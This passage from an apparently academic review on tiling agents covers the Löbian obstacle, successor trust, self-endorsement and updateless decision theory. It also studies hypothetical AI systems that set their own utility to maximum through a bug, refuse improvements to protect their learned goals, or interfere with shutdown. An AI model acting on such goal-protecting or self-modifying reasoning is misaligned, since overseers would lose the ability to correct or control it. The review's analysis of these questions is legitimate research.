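4. By the special assertion, nothing bad will happen for κ − 1 steps after the handover.
5. Together with the first step, that makes κ steps.

The successor can use the same argument about its own successor, so the design tiles. Unlike the theories in the ZF sequence, K is also sound, whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the special assertion is trivially true, so everything K proves is true. If κ is 1, the assertion is that K's theorems are true for κ = 0, which was just shown. The same reasoning applies to every larger number. An outside observer can therefore conclude that the agents are safe for any number of steps. The agents can't draw this conclusion themselves, since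 K doesn't even prove that κ is greater than 0.

This also keeps the agent from putting off pressing the button. Suppose its goal is to get the button pressed within κ steps. K's theorems have to be true even if κ is 0, so the agent can't prove that pressing it tomorrow is good enough, and it presses the button now. But the agent also could never approve any plan, however good, to finish a bridge within κ steps, because building a bridge takes more than zero steps. Parametric polymorphism is much better suited to an agent that has to avoid harm than to one that has to get something done.

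It provides coherent quantified belief only in a weakened form, with κ lowered by one. Weaver shows in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* that the full version is impossible for any consistent theory of the usual kind that contains Peano arithmetic. If a number g doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1 in the theory, a finite check establishes this, so the theory proves it. If g does code such a proof, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including that g doesn't code one. This reasoning can be carried out within the theory, so the theory proves that every case of "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1" has a proof. Coherent quantified belief would then let it prove that *no* number codes a proof of 0 = 1, and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel ruled out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's claim to have met this requirement can therefore hold only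 for a weaker version.

### Acting on what is assertible

The problems of reflective and naturalistic trust are easy to fix if the other reasoner only looks for proofs. Suppose a machine may open a valve once it has proved some statement A. Its assistant, which uses the same theory, reports a proof of A. The report establishes only that A is provable, so the machine has to check the whole proof itself. Weaver observes that the designer could instead let the machine open the valve once it has proved that A is provable.

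This doesn't help in the quantified case, where the machine knows that each instance of a general statement has a proof but can't prove the statement itself. It also doesn't help if the machine has proved "either A is true or A is provable". Proving either half would be enough for the machine to act, but it may not be able to prove either one.

Weaver's more general remedy uses the concept of *assertibility*. A statement is assertible, roughly, if it has a perfect rational justification. In his system, "A is assertible" follows from A, but A doesn't follow from "A is assertible". He also gives up the rule that a statement is either true or not, for statements about assertibility. With these restrictions, the system can prove that all of its own theorems are assertible without running into Löb's theorem. If the machine can prove that A is assertible, a new rule then lets it do whatever A would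 allow.

This covers reflective trust, naturalistic trust and the case of "either A is true or A is provable". It also gives the machine the practical benefit of coherent quantified belief. If every instance of a general statement has a proof, the general statement is assertible, so the machine may act on it even if it can never prove it. Weaver also proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible.

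Weaver adds a requirement for successors that act for themselves. The first agent must show that its goal is assertible κ₁ times over (assertible that it is assertible, and so on), the second must show it κ₂ times over, and so on, with each number one smaller than the one before. The first agent can prove that whatever the second proves is assertible, which adds one layer to the second agent's κ₂ and gives the first agent the κ₁ layers it needs. The first agent must also be able to prove that the second will do something, because an idle successor doesn't achieve the goal.

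Weaver's equations describe a countdown that never ends, which is impossible for an ordinary whole number. They are still consistent, because any contradiction would have to follow from finitely many of them, and a finite countdown is possible if it starts high enough. He suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number. All the agents use the same theory. Their standards of proof seem to differ, but he considers these standards effectively equivalent because the numbers have no definite values. So he also gets trust that tiles indefinitely, but by a nonstandard method, which he thinks is probably unavoidable for the problem as posed.

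### Trusting one's own beliefs

Another approach replaces proof with probability. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 draft, Paul Christiano and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, look for an agent that can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. If its probability for a statement lies strictly between a and b, the agent should be certain of this. They prove that such an assignment exists, but not that any program could compute it.

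The word "strictly" prevents paradoxes. Let G be the sentence "the agent's probability for G is less than 1". If the agent's probability for G were less than 1, the agent would be certain of that, and therefore of G, so its probability for G would be 1, which is a contradiction. So the probability must be 1. The agent is certain that this probability is above 0.999, above 0.9999 and so on, but also that it is below 1. It is therefore wrong about its own probability for G, but by less than any amount it could measure.

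This result is about an agent's knowledge of its own beliefs. It doesn't provide any of the four kinds of trust in its original form, and it includes no rule for building successors. Fallenstein also found in 2014 that the procrastination paradox can return in this setting.

*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, presents a logical inductor, a program that a computer could run in principle. It gives probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day as it finds more proofs. The probabilities work like market prices, and by definition no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

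Such a program comes to trust its later beliefs. Suppose it is unsure whether a very long number is prime. Given that its probability of primality on some later day will be above 95%, its probability today should be at least about 95%. The theorem blurs the cutoff slightly, which excludes sentences like G. The trust is approximate and holds in the long run, so the theorem doesn't limit the program's error on a given day.

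The paper also helps with A1's worry that A0 might find a proof that 3 × 5 is 12. If the theory is consistent, a logical inductor becomes nearly certain that no contradiction will turn up among proofs below a given length, even if that length grows extremely fast from day to day. It learns this from experience, without proving the theory consistent. This gives it a probabilistic counterpart of reflective trust, but only in its own later probabilities. The theorem doesn't cover a successor with a different design, or a successor's choice of actions.

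Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, keeps belief all-or-nothing and changes the logic that governs it. Several standard logics of knowledge include positive introspection, the principle that if an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. This principle serves as fact C in the proof of Löb's theorem. If the agent can also consider sentences about its own knowledge, Löb's theorem follows. These logics also assume that whatever the agent knows is true, which together with Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows every statement, including false ones.

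Ahrenbach's solution drops positive introspection for both knowledge and belief. His agents believe something only if they consider it possible that they know it, but they don't always know whether they do. They can believe of a statement, "if I believe this, it is true," without believing the statement itself, so Löb's theorem no longer follows.

The logic is still not safe for knowledge. Let D be the sentence "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, then D would be true, and the agent wouldn't know it. So the agent doesn't know D. This conclusion is D itself, so we have proved D. Ahrenbach keeps the rule that an agent knows everything the logic proves, so the agent also knows D, which is a contradiction. The argument is a version of one that the logician Richard Montague published in 1963, and it doesn't use positive introspection. Ahrenbach insists that a logic for humanlike agents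 has to allow sentences about themselves, so he can't easily exclude D.

A1 couldn't use this remedy either, because fact C follows from how proof checking works in arithmetic, and A1 can't give up C while it reasons in T. Ahrenbach models an agent's own knowledge and belief. His models include no successor for the agent to approve, and his logics provide none of the four kinds of trust.

### Approving successors by expected utility

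Demski and colleagues also study when an agent approves of its successors, but they define trust differently. In their model, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version when given the chance. The agent compares expected utilities and doesn't have to prove that its successor is sound.

Demski and colleagues' first result concerns the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once. They assume that a policy's value depends only on its outward behavior. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another that behaves the same way without the rewrite, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They find this result unsatisfying because one calculation settles every future choice, so no version of the agent has to rely on another whose choices it can't foresee. The agent therefore tiles without meeting the Vingean principle.

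They then consider Dai's original version of UDT, which chooses a response to one observation at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a green and a red button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent assigns probability q to its other choice being green, then green is worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q). It presses red whenever q is below one third, although pressing green both times would pay twice as much.

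An agent that foresaw this might want to rewrite itself. The second result assumes that no such traps exist, which Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable". They replace this with narrower assumptions, the most important being that the agent expects the option its calculation will select to be at least as good as any option it could name now. This is closer to assuming that the agent trusts the procedure itself.

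*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and undated working note, points out that the resulting theorem still assumes logical omniscience. The agent must know how good its later choice will be without knowing what that choice is. This matters because an agent that knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would have little trouble predicting its successor's actions.

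The note tries to remove the assumption by using agents based on logical inductors. It argues that an error in the agent's expectations about its later choice can increase the appeal of a rewrite by at most the size of the error. Under further assumptions about how the agent learns and how its choices are related, these errors average out to zero over time. Rare errors could still occur, however, and one bad rewrite may be enough to break reflective stability. The note has had no visible review, so its theorems are best treated as a proposal.

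*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. None of these recent proposals provides reflective or naturalistic trust in the original sense, because both are about acting on proofs.

All the remedies change either the theory an agent reasons in or the standard its reasoning has to meet, but not what the agent does in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent with Weaver's rule about assertibility, or with a logical inductor's probabilities, still takes both boxes. Demski and colleagues' agents can take one box, but only because they already use UDT.

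### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

In the comments on *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, a 2013 LessWrong post by Luke Muehlhauser, readers argued about whether the Löbian obstacle matters much in practice. The case that it doesn't came from program analysis, the field that proves facts about how software will behave. No program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop, but programmers still prove useful things about particular programs, such as that one never reads outside its allotted memory. If a program is too complicated to analyze, they can write a simpler version. An AI that wanted to rewrite itself could likewise make only changes it can prove safe.

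The reply was that the obstacle affects every successor that acts on proofs in the agent's own theory, not just safe changes that happen to lack proofs. Writing the successor more simply therefore doesn't help.

The reply is right about A1, but the objection still has force. A designer can show that a program stays within its memory without showing that everything the program might prove is true. If the designer can express safety as a fixed list of properties like this one, an agent can check them in each new version without asserting its own soundness. The obstacle returns when safety depends on the truth of the successor's conclusions. John Harrison met it in that form in 2006, when he set out to verify HOL Light, a proof-checking program he had written, using HOL Light itself. He could prove its logic consistent only by leaving out one of the axioms or by working in a stronger system.

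*The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no automatic check that must accept or reject every proposed update can accept all the real improvements and nothing else. For any such check, someone can write an update that runs the check on its own code, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. The obstacle here is undecidability, as in program analysis, and doesn't involve Löb's theorem. As the objection would suggest, practical limits get around it. A check that scores each update by running it for a fixed time, and has only a finite list to consider, can reliably find one that improves the score. But the score is only a stand-in for what the designer wants, and the paper constructs a series of updates in which every step raises the score and makes the program worse.

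## Having one property without the other

The remedies for the Löbian obstacle do not change an agent's choice in Newcomb's problem, which suggests that the agent's decision rule and its grounds for trusting a successor are separate parts that a designer could vary independently. Pairing each of two decision rules with each of two formal theories gives four agents, with or without self-endorsement and with or without successor trust.

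### Four agents

The four agents are original to this report. Each has two jobs. It will play Newcomb's problem once, with a Predictor that is never wrong. It will then work at the two registers, solving equations that haven't arrived yet, and will lose $1,000 for any wrong pair. Before the Predictor examines it, the agent may replace itself with a successor that does both jobs.

An agent decides using either CDT or Gloria's rule, which is to read the payoff of each type of choice from a table and make the choice with the highest payoff. For the registers, it may write a pair, or build something that writes pairs, only after proving that no wrong pair will result. It looks for this proof either in Peano arithmetic (PA), with some added facts about the registers, or in Fallenstein's theory K. An agent that uses K has to prove safety only over the next κ steps, so it can approve an exact copy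 of itself.

| Decision rule | Theory | Prefers another algorithm? | Can prove a copy safe at the registers? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDT | K | Yes | Yes | Successor trust only |
| Gloria's | PA | No | No | Self-endorsement only |
| Gloria's | K | No | Yes | Both |
| CDT | PA | Yes | No | Neither |

**CDT with K.** This agent runs the code of each possible successor on Newcomb's problem to completion, so it knows exactly how each one behaves. It prefers a one-boxing version to an exact copy of itself because the one-boxing version earns $1,000,000 and the copy earns $1,000.

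An agent that runs its successor's code works out the successor's actions in advance, which isn't successor trust. The agent needs trust at the registers, where it hasn't seen the equations. It can prove in K that the copy won't write a wrong pair in the next κ steps, and it can prove the same about the one-boxing version, which follows the same rule there. It therefore trusts both successors with the registers, but it prefers the one-boxing version because that version wins the million.

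An agent that uses Gloria's rule and acts on proofs in PA takes one box and, like Gloria, has no reason to want another algorithm. But the Löbian obstacle keeps it from handing the registers to an exact copy, which would also act on proofs in PA, so it has to solve the equations itself. It would turn down a CDT agent that acts on proofs in PA for the same reason, so its refusal doesn't depend on how the successor plays Newcomb's problem.

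An agent that uses Gloria's rule with K takes one box, doesn't want a different algorithm, and can leave the registers to a copy for κ steps. The closest published designs are the updateless agents that Demski and colleagues study, but those agents compare expected utilities and don't need proofs.

A CDT agent that reasons in PA wants to become a one-boxer, but it can't approve a one-boxing version of itself because that version would still act on PA proofs at the registers. It can approve a much simpler program that takes the opaque box and then switches off. If the register work is worth less than $999,000 to the agent, it will choose the simple program and give up that work, although a one-boxing version of itself could have done both jobs.

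The four agents show that neither property implies the other. They don't show how often agents in practice have one property without the other, since a trained agent may not have separate parts for deciding and checking.

### Endorsing an algorithm without vouching for it

One might object that the agent with Gloria's rule and PA doesn't really endorse its algorithm, because it can't prove that its later conclusions will be true, and it seems odd to be content with a procedure whose results one can't vouch for.

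Whether this is right depends on whether the agent is given the mapping from choices to outcomes or has to prove it. In Newcomb's problem, the agent is given the mapping as a two-row table. To confirm that no algorithm beats its own, it only has to see that $1,000,000 is the larger payoff, without assuming that whatever PA proves is true.

At the registers, the agent has no table. The value of keeping its algorithm depends on which pairs it will write once the equations arrive, and it can't prove in advance that they will be right. It can't finish comparing its algorithm with others, so it can't be said to endorse its algorithm for that job. If someone gave it a reliable table listing $20 for building the copy (the payment for a correct pair) and $0 for doing nothing, it would build the copy.

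The objection is therefore correct about the registers but wrong about Newcomb's problem. This is one reason a claim of self-endorsement should state which class of problems it covers. Real problems seldom come with a table of payoffs, and an agent that had to prove every payoff might endorse its algorithm over only a very small class.

### The same knowledge with a different threshold

An agent's verdict on a copy of itself can change with the payoff it requires, even if it learns nothing new. For example, a CDT agent might be able to run any successor's code and accept any successor that will earn at least a certain amount. If the Predictor is perfect and has not yet made its prediction, a copy will earn $1,000 and a one-boxing version $1,000,000.

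With a threshold of $1,000, the agent accepts both the copy and the one-boxing version, so it doesn't approve only successors like itself. With a threshold of $500,000, it rejects the copy but still accepts the one-boxing version. The higher threshold makes the agent harder to satisfy but doesn't change what it can prove or how the copy behaves.

The threshold at which the verdict changes depends on the game. If the Predictor is right 90% of the time, two-boxers average $101,000, so the agent accepts a copy at any threshold up to that amount.

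The reverse can happen too. If the threshold stays at $1,000 but the agent must prove in PA that its successor will never write a wrong pair at the registers, it can no longer approve a copy of itself, even though $1,000 would still satisfy it. Whether an agent approves a copy of itself depends on both what would satisfy it and what it can establish.

### Why watching for rewrites isn't enough

An agent that has access to its own code but leaves it unchanged may be content with its algorithm, like Gloria, or it may want to change but be unable to approve any available successor. An agent that insists on proofs in PA is in the second position if all its possible successors also act on proofs in PA.

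The same problem affects definitions of tiling that refer only to self-modification. *seeking collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post inviting people to join a tiling project, counts a set of properties as tiling if agents with those properties will avoid changing them whenever they self-modify. An agent that can never approve a self-modification meets this condition trivially.

An agent may rewrite itself even if nothing is wrong with its decision theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper describes a self-distrusting agent that starts with the theory PA+2 and steps down to PA+1. PA+1 asserts that PA is sound, and PA+2 asserts that PA+1 is sound. The agent can therefore vouch for a future self that uses PA+1 but not for one that uses PA+2.

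This agent would rewrite itself to use a weaker proof system even if it made all its choices by Gloria's rule. The rewrite wouldn't mean that its decision theory was bad, and replacing the theory wouldn't help. By the same reasoning, the agent would later want to move from PA+1 to PA, since it can't vouch for its own future conclusions in PA+1 either.

An observer can learn more by changing what the agent knows. Suppose the agent receives a table of what each possible successor will earn and accepts it as reliable.

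- A CDT agent that expects to meet the Predictor still replaces itself with a one-boxer, because the table confirms that one-boxers earn more.
- An agent that refused to build a copy only because it lacked a proof now builds one.
- The self-distrusting agent has no more reason to step down if the table shows that it will do just as well with PA+2.

If reliable information changes the agent's decision, the agent probably lacked trust. If the agent still wants the rewrite, it probably prefers a different algorithm. The test is awkward for an agent that acts only on proofs, because it can use the table only if someone adds the table's contents to its axioms, which alters the agent being tested.

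### When an agent predicts its modified self correctly

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked which agents would make harmful changes to themselves if every action also selected their next policy. They compared three ways for an agent to work out what a rewrite is worth:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future outcome with the utility function it will have at that time. It does best by giving itself a utility function that assigns the top score to everything.
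- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions, whatever rewrite it makes. It sees no difference between making a rewrite and not making it, so it may damage itself by accident.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and correctly takes into account that the new policy will choose its later actions.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that sets its utility to 1 for every outcome. A hedonistic agent types the command and loses interest in chess. A realistic agent doesn't, because a future self that was satisfied with any move would win fewer games.

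They prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally in the situations the agent actually reaches. At each step, an agent that is choosing optimally won't adopt a policy that would act worse after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so adopting that policy would lower its expected utility. It may still make harmless changes, such as one that speeds up its calculations.

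The theorem's assumptions exclude the hard cases, so it doesn't prove that rational agents have both self-endorsement and successor trust. A realistic agent predicts its modified self correctly, so it never has to trust a successor whose actions it can't foresee. Everitt and colleagues say later work should relax this assumption. They also assume that the agent's observations can depend on its outward actions but not on how it rewrites itself. That appears to rule out a Predictor that reads the agent's code before filling the box. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the claim that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to prepare for Newcomb's problem.

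A realistic agent can also object to part of its own design when no Predictor is involved. Designers often make a learning program explore, sometimes trying actions that don't look best in case its beliefs are wrong. Exploring usually lowers the program's expected utility under its present beliefs, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop. It knows what both versions would do and prefers the one that doesn't explore.

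An agent might also never rewrite itself because it doesn't know what the rewrites would do. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard requires a strict increase in value before an agent modifies itself, and proves that such an agent never will. Everitt and colleagues point out that his result also holds for ignorant agents, which see no gain in any rewrite and so stay as they are. From the outside, an ignorant agent under this rule looks like a realistic agent that has considered its options and found nothing better.

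An agent that predicts well can still make a disastrous change to itself if it tolerates small losses. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* considers an agent that may take any action whose value is close enough to the best. For example, suppose the agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step, counts each step for 90% as much as the one before, and accepts any action that falls short of the best by up to 0.01. The most it can expect to earn from any step onward, valued at that step, is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A rewrite that eliminates all earnings from the 67th step onward therefore lowers the expected total, valued today, by at most 10 × 0.9^66, or about 0.0096. That is within the margin, so the agent may accept the rewrite and earn nothing from the 67th step onward.

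Other mistakes don't grow this way. If an agent always takes the action it considers best, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 0.2 out of 10, however long it has been able to rewrite itself. The paper also gives a fixed limit on the loss from inaccurate beliefs about the environment. These are all worst-case figures, and most careless agents would do better. But the example shows that an agent can foresee exactly what its successor will do and still approve a disastrous successor, because the disaster is far enough in the future to look small.

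### An AI that declines to improve itself

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a more capable AI system would threaten its predecessor for the same reasons that it would threaten people. The argument is based on the fear that a successor won't share its predecessor's goals. Many forecasts instead assume that an AI system able to make itself more capable would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal.

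In one of his examples, humans reward an AI for making paperclips, and it learns to value bending metal into the shape of a paperclip. This AI could train a more capable one with the same reward. The new system might discover that casting paperclips in molds is faster and learn to value casting. The new system would make more paperclips, but the original AI values bending, so it would consider the new system a dangerous failure. The original AI can't easily copy its own goal into the new system, because training has spread that goal across billions of parameters (the numbers that determine how the system behaves), where nobody knows how to read it.

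Salib expects AI systems to understand this danger before they can improve themselves, and to be able to improve themselves before they can control the goals of the resulting system. A system that could improve itself but not control those goals would wait until it could pass its own goals on to a more capable successor, and then go ahead. It would wait because it didn't trust the successor, not because it was content with its existing algorithm.

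Salib argues that even an exact copy of an AI, with the same code and learned goals, could conflict with the original, because those goals may refer to the system itself. If an AI wants to maximize the metal that it bends itself, its copy will want to maximize the metal that the copy bends, and the two will compete for metal. The original could predict the copy perfectly and approve of how it makes decisions, and still not want it to exist. Neither a better decision theory nor a stronger theory for proofs would remove this conflict.

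Salib's argument applies only to systems that act to protect their own goals. He sets aside narrow tools that people could use to improve AI, and he accepts that people may go on building more capable systems whatever the existing ones prefer. His prediction that progress will level off at around human ability is therefore much less certain than his point that an AI can have a good reason to refuse an improvement it would otherwise want.

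### Comparing the two properties

Self-endorsement and successor trust also differ in what the agent does when it is unsure. An agent unsure whether it endorses its algorithm tends to keep it, since it already has the algorithm and needs a reason to change. If it is unsure whether to trust a successor, it tends not to build one, since it usually hasn't done so yet and needs a reason to go ahead. Because the agent tends to change nothing in either case, the two are easy to confuse from the outside.

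Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which needs a proof before any rewrite, combines both defaults. If the machine never changes, it may have no useful rewrite available, or it may be unable to prove that one is useful. The self-distrusting agent doesn't fit this pattern, because it treats its own future self as a successor. It needs a reason to trust that self before it can stay as it is, and switching to a weaker theory becomes the safer option.

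| | Self-endorsement | Successor trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attitude | A preference among algorithms | Knowledge that a successor will serve the goal |
| Relative to | The agent's present standards, a class of problems and the alternatives it considers | The agent's goal, its standard of evidence and the particular successor |
| Usual default | Keep the present algorithm | Don't build the successor |
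| Typical failure | The agent wants to replace an algorithm that it understands well | The agent turns down a successor that is in fact safe |
| Remedy | A different decision rule | A different theory, or a standard weaker than proof |

If the CDT agent that uses PA switched to K, it could approve a one-boxing version of itself that also works at the registers, so it would no longer have to choose between the million and the register work. It would still need to make that change before the Predictor looked. If it kept PA but replaced CDT with Gloria's rule, it would take one box without rewriting itself, but it would have to solve every equation itself.

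## Where the two properties depend on each other

Most agents lack a reliable table of payoffs like the one that lets Gloria endorse her algorithm. They have to estimate how well their algorithm will do, and that estimate depends on how much they trust their own later reasoning.

### Predicting one's own later choices

Suppose an agent will face the register problem tomorrow. Unlike A1, it uses quick methods that always produce a pair of numbers, but the pair is sometimes wrong. Today it can keep its algorithm or replace it with a routine that leaves the registers blank and earns $0. Let p be the agent's probability that its pair will be right. Keeping the algorithm is worth $20p − $1,000(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is more than about 98%.

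If the agent is 99% confident in the methods it would use tomorrow, it expects to gain $9.80, so it keeps its algorithm. At 95%, it expects to lose $31, so it prefers the routine that does nothing. Its goal, decision rule and methods are the same in both cases, so whether it endorses its own algorithm depends on how reliable it thinks those methods are.

This requirement is much weaker than A1's. The agent needs only a rough estimate, good enough to rank its algorithm against the alternatives.

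Even an agent that never considers rewriting itself makes the same kind of estimate whenever it plans. Someone who buys the ingredients for tomorrow's dinner relies on her later self to cook it. When Yudkowsky announced the tiling paper in 2013, a reader asked why it was about self-modification rather than planning. The reader argued that an agent stopped by the Löbian obstacle couldn't make even simple plans, because it couldn't rule out that its future self would do something crazy. Anyone who built a capable AI would therefore have to solve the problem, whether or not they cared about safety. If so, inviting more people to work on it in public might speed up AI in general.

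One reply was that humans had to evolve the ability to predict themselves, but not with extremely high reliability. People make plans without proving that their later selves will be sensible, and an AI could become very capable while predicting itself no better than people do. Such an AI might still corrupt its goal somewhere in a long series of rewrites.

The reader then asked why people couldn't leave the problem to the AI. If humans can build an AI with a solution even though they have no built-in one themselves, an early AI should be able to do the same for the next. The reply gave two reasons not to wait. If the problem would take people years, it would also take years for an AI about as good at research as its designers. And until somebody solves it, designers can't use mathematical logic in the straightforward way to set up an AI's reasoning about its successors.

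Planning and self-modification seem to raise the same logical problem, but mistakes in self-modification can be harder to undo. A planner who misjudges tomorrow's self can usually make a new plan the day after, while an agent that installs a successor with the wrong goal may leave nobody who wants to correct it.

### Trust as having no wish to interfere

Demski and colleagues define trust as not preferring to modify the other party. They apply this definition to "agent-moments", each of which makes a single decision. The *trustor* is an agent-moment that can modify another, the *trustee*, and any claim of trust is relative to a stated set of possible modifications. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent's earlier moments trust its later ones and the possible modifications include some that would remove those properties.

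A property rarely tiles by itself. If the argument that an agent will keep a safety rule depends on how the agent makes forecasts, its forecasting method must persist too. Demski and colleagues therefore usually ask whether a whole design tiles.

The trustor and trustee can also be different agents. If a person is the trustor and an AI system is the trustee, the question is when the person can justifiably leave the system's decisions alone. If the roles are reversed, the question is whether the system would want to interfere with a person trying to shut it down. Demski and colleagues hope for theorems that help with both cases, but they say such theorems are far from giving significant practical advice.

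Trust in this sense is close to self-endorsement, because both mean not preferring a change. A trustor can even trust a mediocre trustee if every available modification would make it worse. Trust can fail either because the trustor wants a different choice from the one the trustee would make, or because it shares the trustee's aims but doubts its calculations.

### When evidence divides an agent from its later self

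In counterfactual mugging, before the agent learns how the coin landed, it wants a policy of paying Omega. Once it learns the result, it updates and refuses to pay, although its goal is the same. The earlier self can predict this refusal exactly and would prefer to modify the later self, even given a proof that the later self reasons soundly.

An updateless agent avoids the conflict because all its agent-moments judge choices by the same initial probabilities. Demski and colleagues use a lower-stakes version of the game to show when evidence still matters to such an agent. Omega asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. The coin's bias is unknown, with every possible bias equally likely, and the agent first watches some practice tosses.

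Suppose that, when the coin lands tails, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after the practice tosses it actually saw. Let h be the probability of heads, given those tosses. Paying is worth $100(1 − h) − $10h, so the agent should pay if h is below 10/11, or about 91%. After eight heads in a row, h is 9/10 and the updateless agent pays. After ten, h is 11/12 and it refuses. An ordinary updating agent would also choose this rule for its later self if it could choose after the practice tosses and before the final one.

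Now suppose that if the coin lands tails, Omega considers every series of practice tosses the agent might have seen, and gives the $100 with the overall probability that the agent would have paid. The updateless agent then pays even after ten heads, because a policy of refusing in that case would lower its chance of getting the $100 whenever the coin lands tails, whatever practice tosses it had seen.

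So learning something puts an agent in conflict with its earlier self only when its response to one observation affects what it gets after another, or how likely each observation is. If those effects are negligible, an updateless agent behaves much as an updating one would. In the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky also says that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant to remain dynamically consistent. The reply agrees, and adds that such an agent may still decide not to let some later action depend on what it learns, perhaps because other agents would exploit this.

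A defender of CDT can say that the earlier and later agent-moments are answering different questions, one about policies and the other about acts. Demski rejects this in *Coherent Care* (2026). He argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, much as an animal's parts all serve the animal, so good advice to one part shouldn't set it against the others. One test he considers is whether another set of choices would be better for some agent-moments and worse for none. That test doesn't settle counterfactual mugging, because the agent-moment that has seen heads does worse by paying. Demski thinks a shared purpose can be defined in other ways, but a causal theorist could reasonably ask why the agent-moment that pays should accept them.

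### A tiling theorem for an updateless agent

If an agent and its later self share the same initial probabilities, the agent has one less reason to distrust its later self. It may still doubt that its later self will calculate well. The main theorem in Demski and colleagues' 2025 paper, which concerns Dai's original version of UDT (UDT 1.0), rules out this doubt by assumption.

Suppose a robot is playing chess by post. Today it can solder its own circuits so that tomorrow it will make a particular knight move. It can also pretend to solder, in a way that no outside observer could tell from the real thing. The theorem says that the robot won't strictly prefer to solder, and the argument goes as follows:

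1. Soldering is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder and then making the knight move anyway. This assumes that nobody rewards or punishes the rewiring itself. It also assumes that a rewrite can change the response to only one other observation, and can't force further rewrites.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary act today and a move tomorrow, which is true by the definition of "best".
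3. The robot expects to do at least as well as that combination if it picks the best act for today and leaves tomorrow's move to a calculation of which combination is best. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "Faith in Joint Argmax".
4. The robot is certain that a calculation about tomorrow's move alone would select the same move. This rules out the coordination failures to which UDT 1.0 is prone.
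5. The robot is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, which considers tomorrow's move alone. So leaving its circuits as they are is already worth at least as much as soldering them.

The robot doesn't have to know which move it will make, so the theorem allows for a successor whose choices the agent can't foresee. But line 3 is almost as strong a requirement as knowing the move. Suppose the knight move gives a 70% chance of winning. The robot thinks that, left to itself, it will find that move with probability 80% and otherwise make one that wins 60% of the time. It therefore puts its chance of winning at 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 60% = 68%, and would rather solder. Line 3 excludes this case by requiring the robot to value its own unknown choice at 70% or more. Demski and colleagues call this almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

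This is the same confidence that the agent at the registers needed before it would keep its algorithm. The theorem shows which further assumptions turn that confidence into self-endorsement, but not how a limited agent could gain the confidence or when it would be justified. It also shows only that the robot doesn't *strictly* prefer to solder, so an indifferent robot might still do so.

### What the theorem leaves out

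Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches. They expect later work to relax the limit on rewrites in line 1 but not remove it, at least for agents that learn from experience. A permanent rewrite might change infinitely many later choices, and an agent never reaches a time when it has seen all the consequences.

The theorem also assumes that rewrites are a special class of acts that are sure to work. Demski relaxed this assumption in a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, in which the agent believes any act has some chance of disrupting its computation. In his January 2026 *Understanding Trust Project Update*, he calls the paper an incremental improvement. In the later *Coherent Care*, he is still trying to narrow his ideas down to an achievable next theorem.

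Learning might supply the confidence that line 3 assumes. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries this. In one of its proofs, the agent commits to trying every combination of ordinary act and later response repeatedly, but less and less often. But Everitt and colleagues found that an agent that predicts itself correctly may want to stop exploring. The note's result can still hold because the result concerns an average over time, and exploration takes up a shrinking share of the steps. On a given exploratory step, however, the agent may know a better act and want a rewrite that would let it take that act.

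A harder problem is that all the agent-moments are supposed to agree on the initial probabilities, but an agent with limited computing power must start from ones it has not had time to think through. A logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. An updateless agent built on one would make its later selves agree by having them all defer to its earliest, least informed beliefs.

Demski and colleagues want such an agent to act as if it had updated whenever that is advantageous. They don't yet know how to achieve this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. An unpublished proposal by Sam Eisenstat treats the agent's whole list of later beliefs as its observation. That list, written out in full, is far too long for the agent to have already assigned it a probability, so the proposal adds rules for beliefs about such long statements.

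In *Coherent Care*, Demski considers it a real disadvantage of UDT that it needs initial probabilities, whereas CDT and EDT need only the agent's present beliefs (and, for CDT, causal information). He thinks this disadvantage is especially serious if the agent's basic concepts can change. An agent could respond by choosing new initial probabilities whenever it thinks of new possibilities. But *Open-minded updatelessness* reports that such an agent can't in general both follow the policy that is best in advance and avoid exploitation by others, who might introduce it to new ideas for their own benefit.

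### The five-and-ten problem

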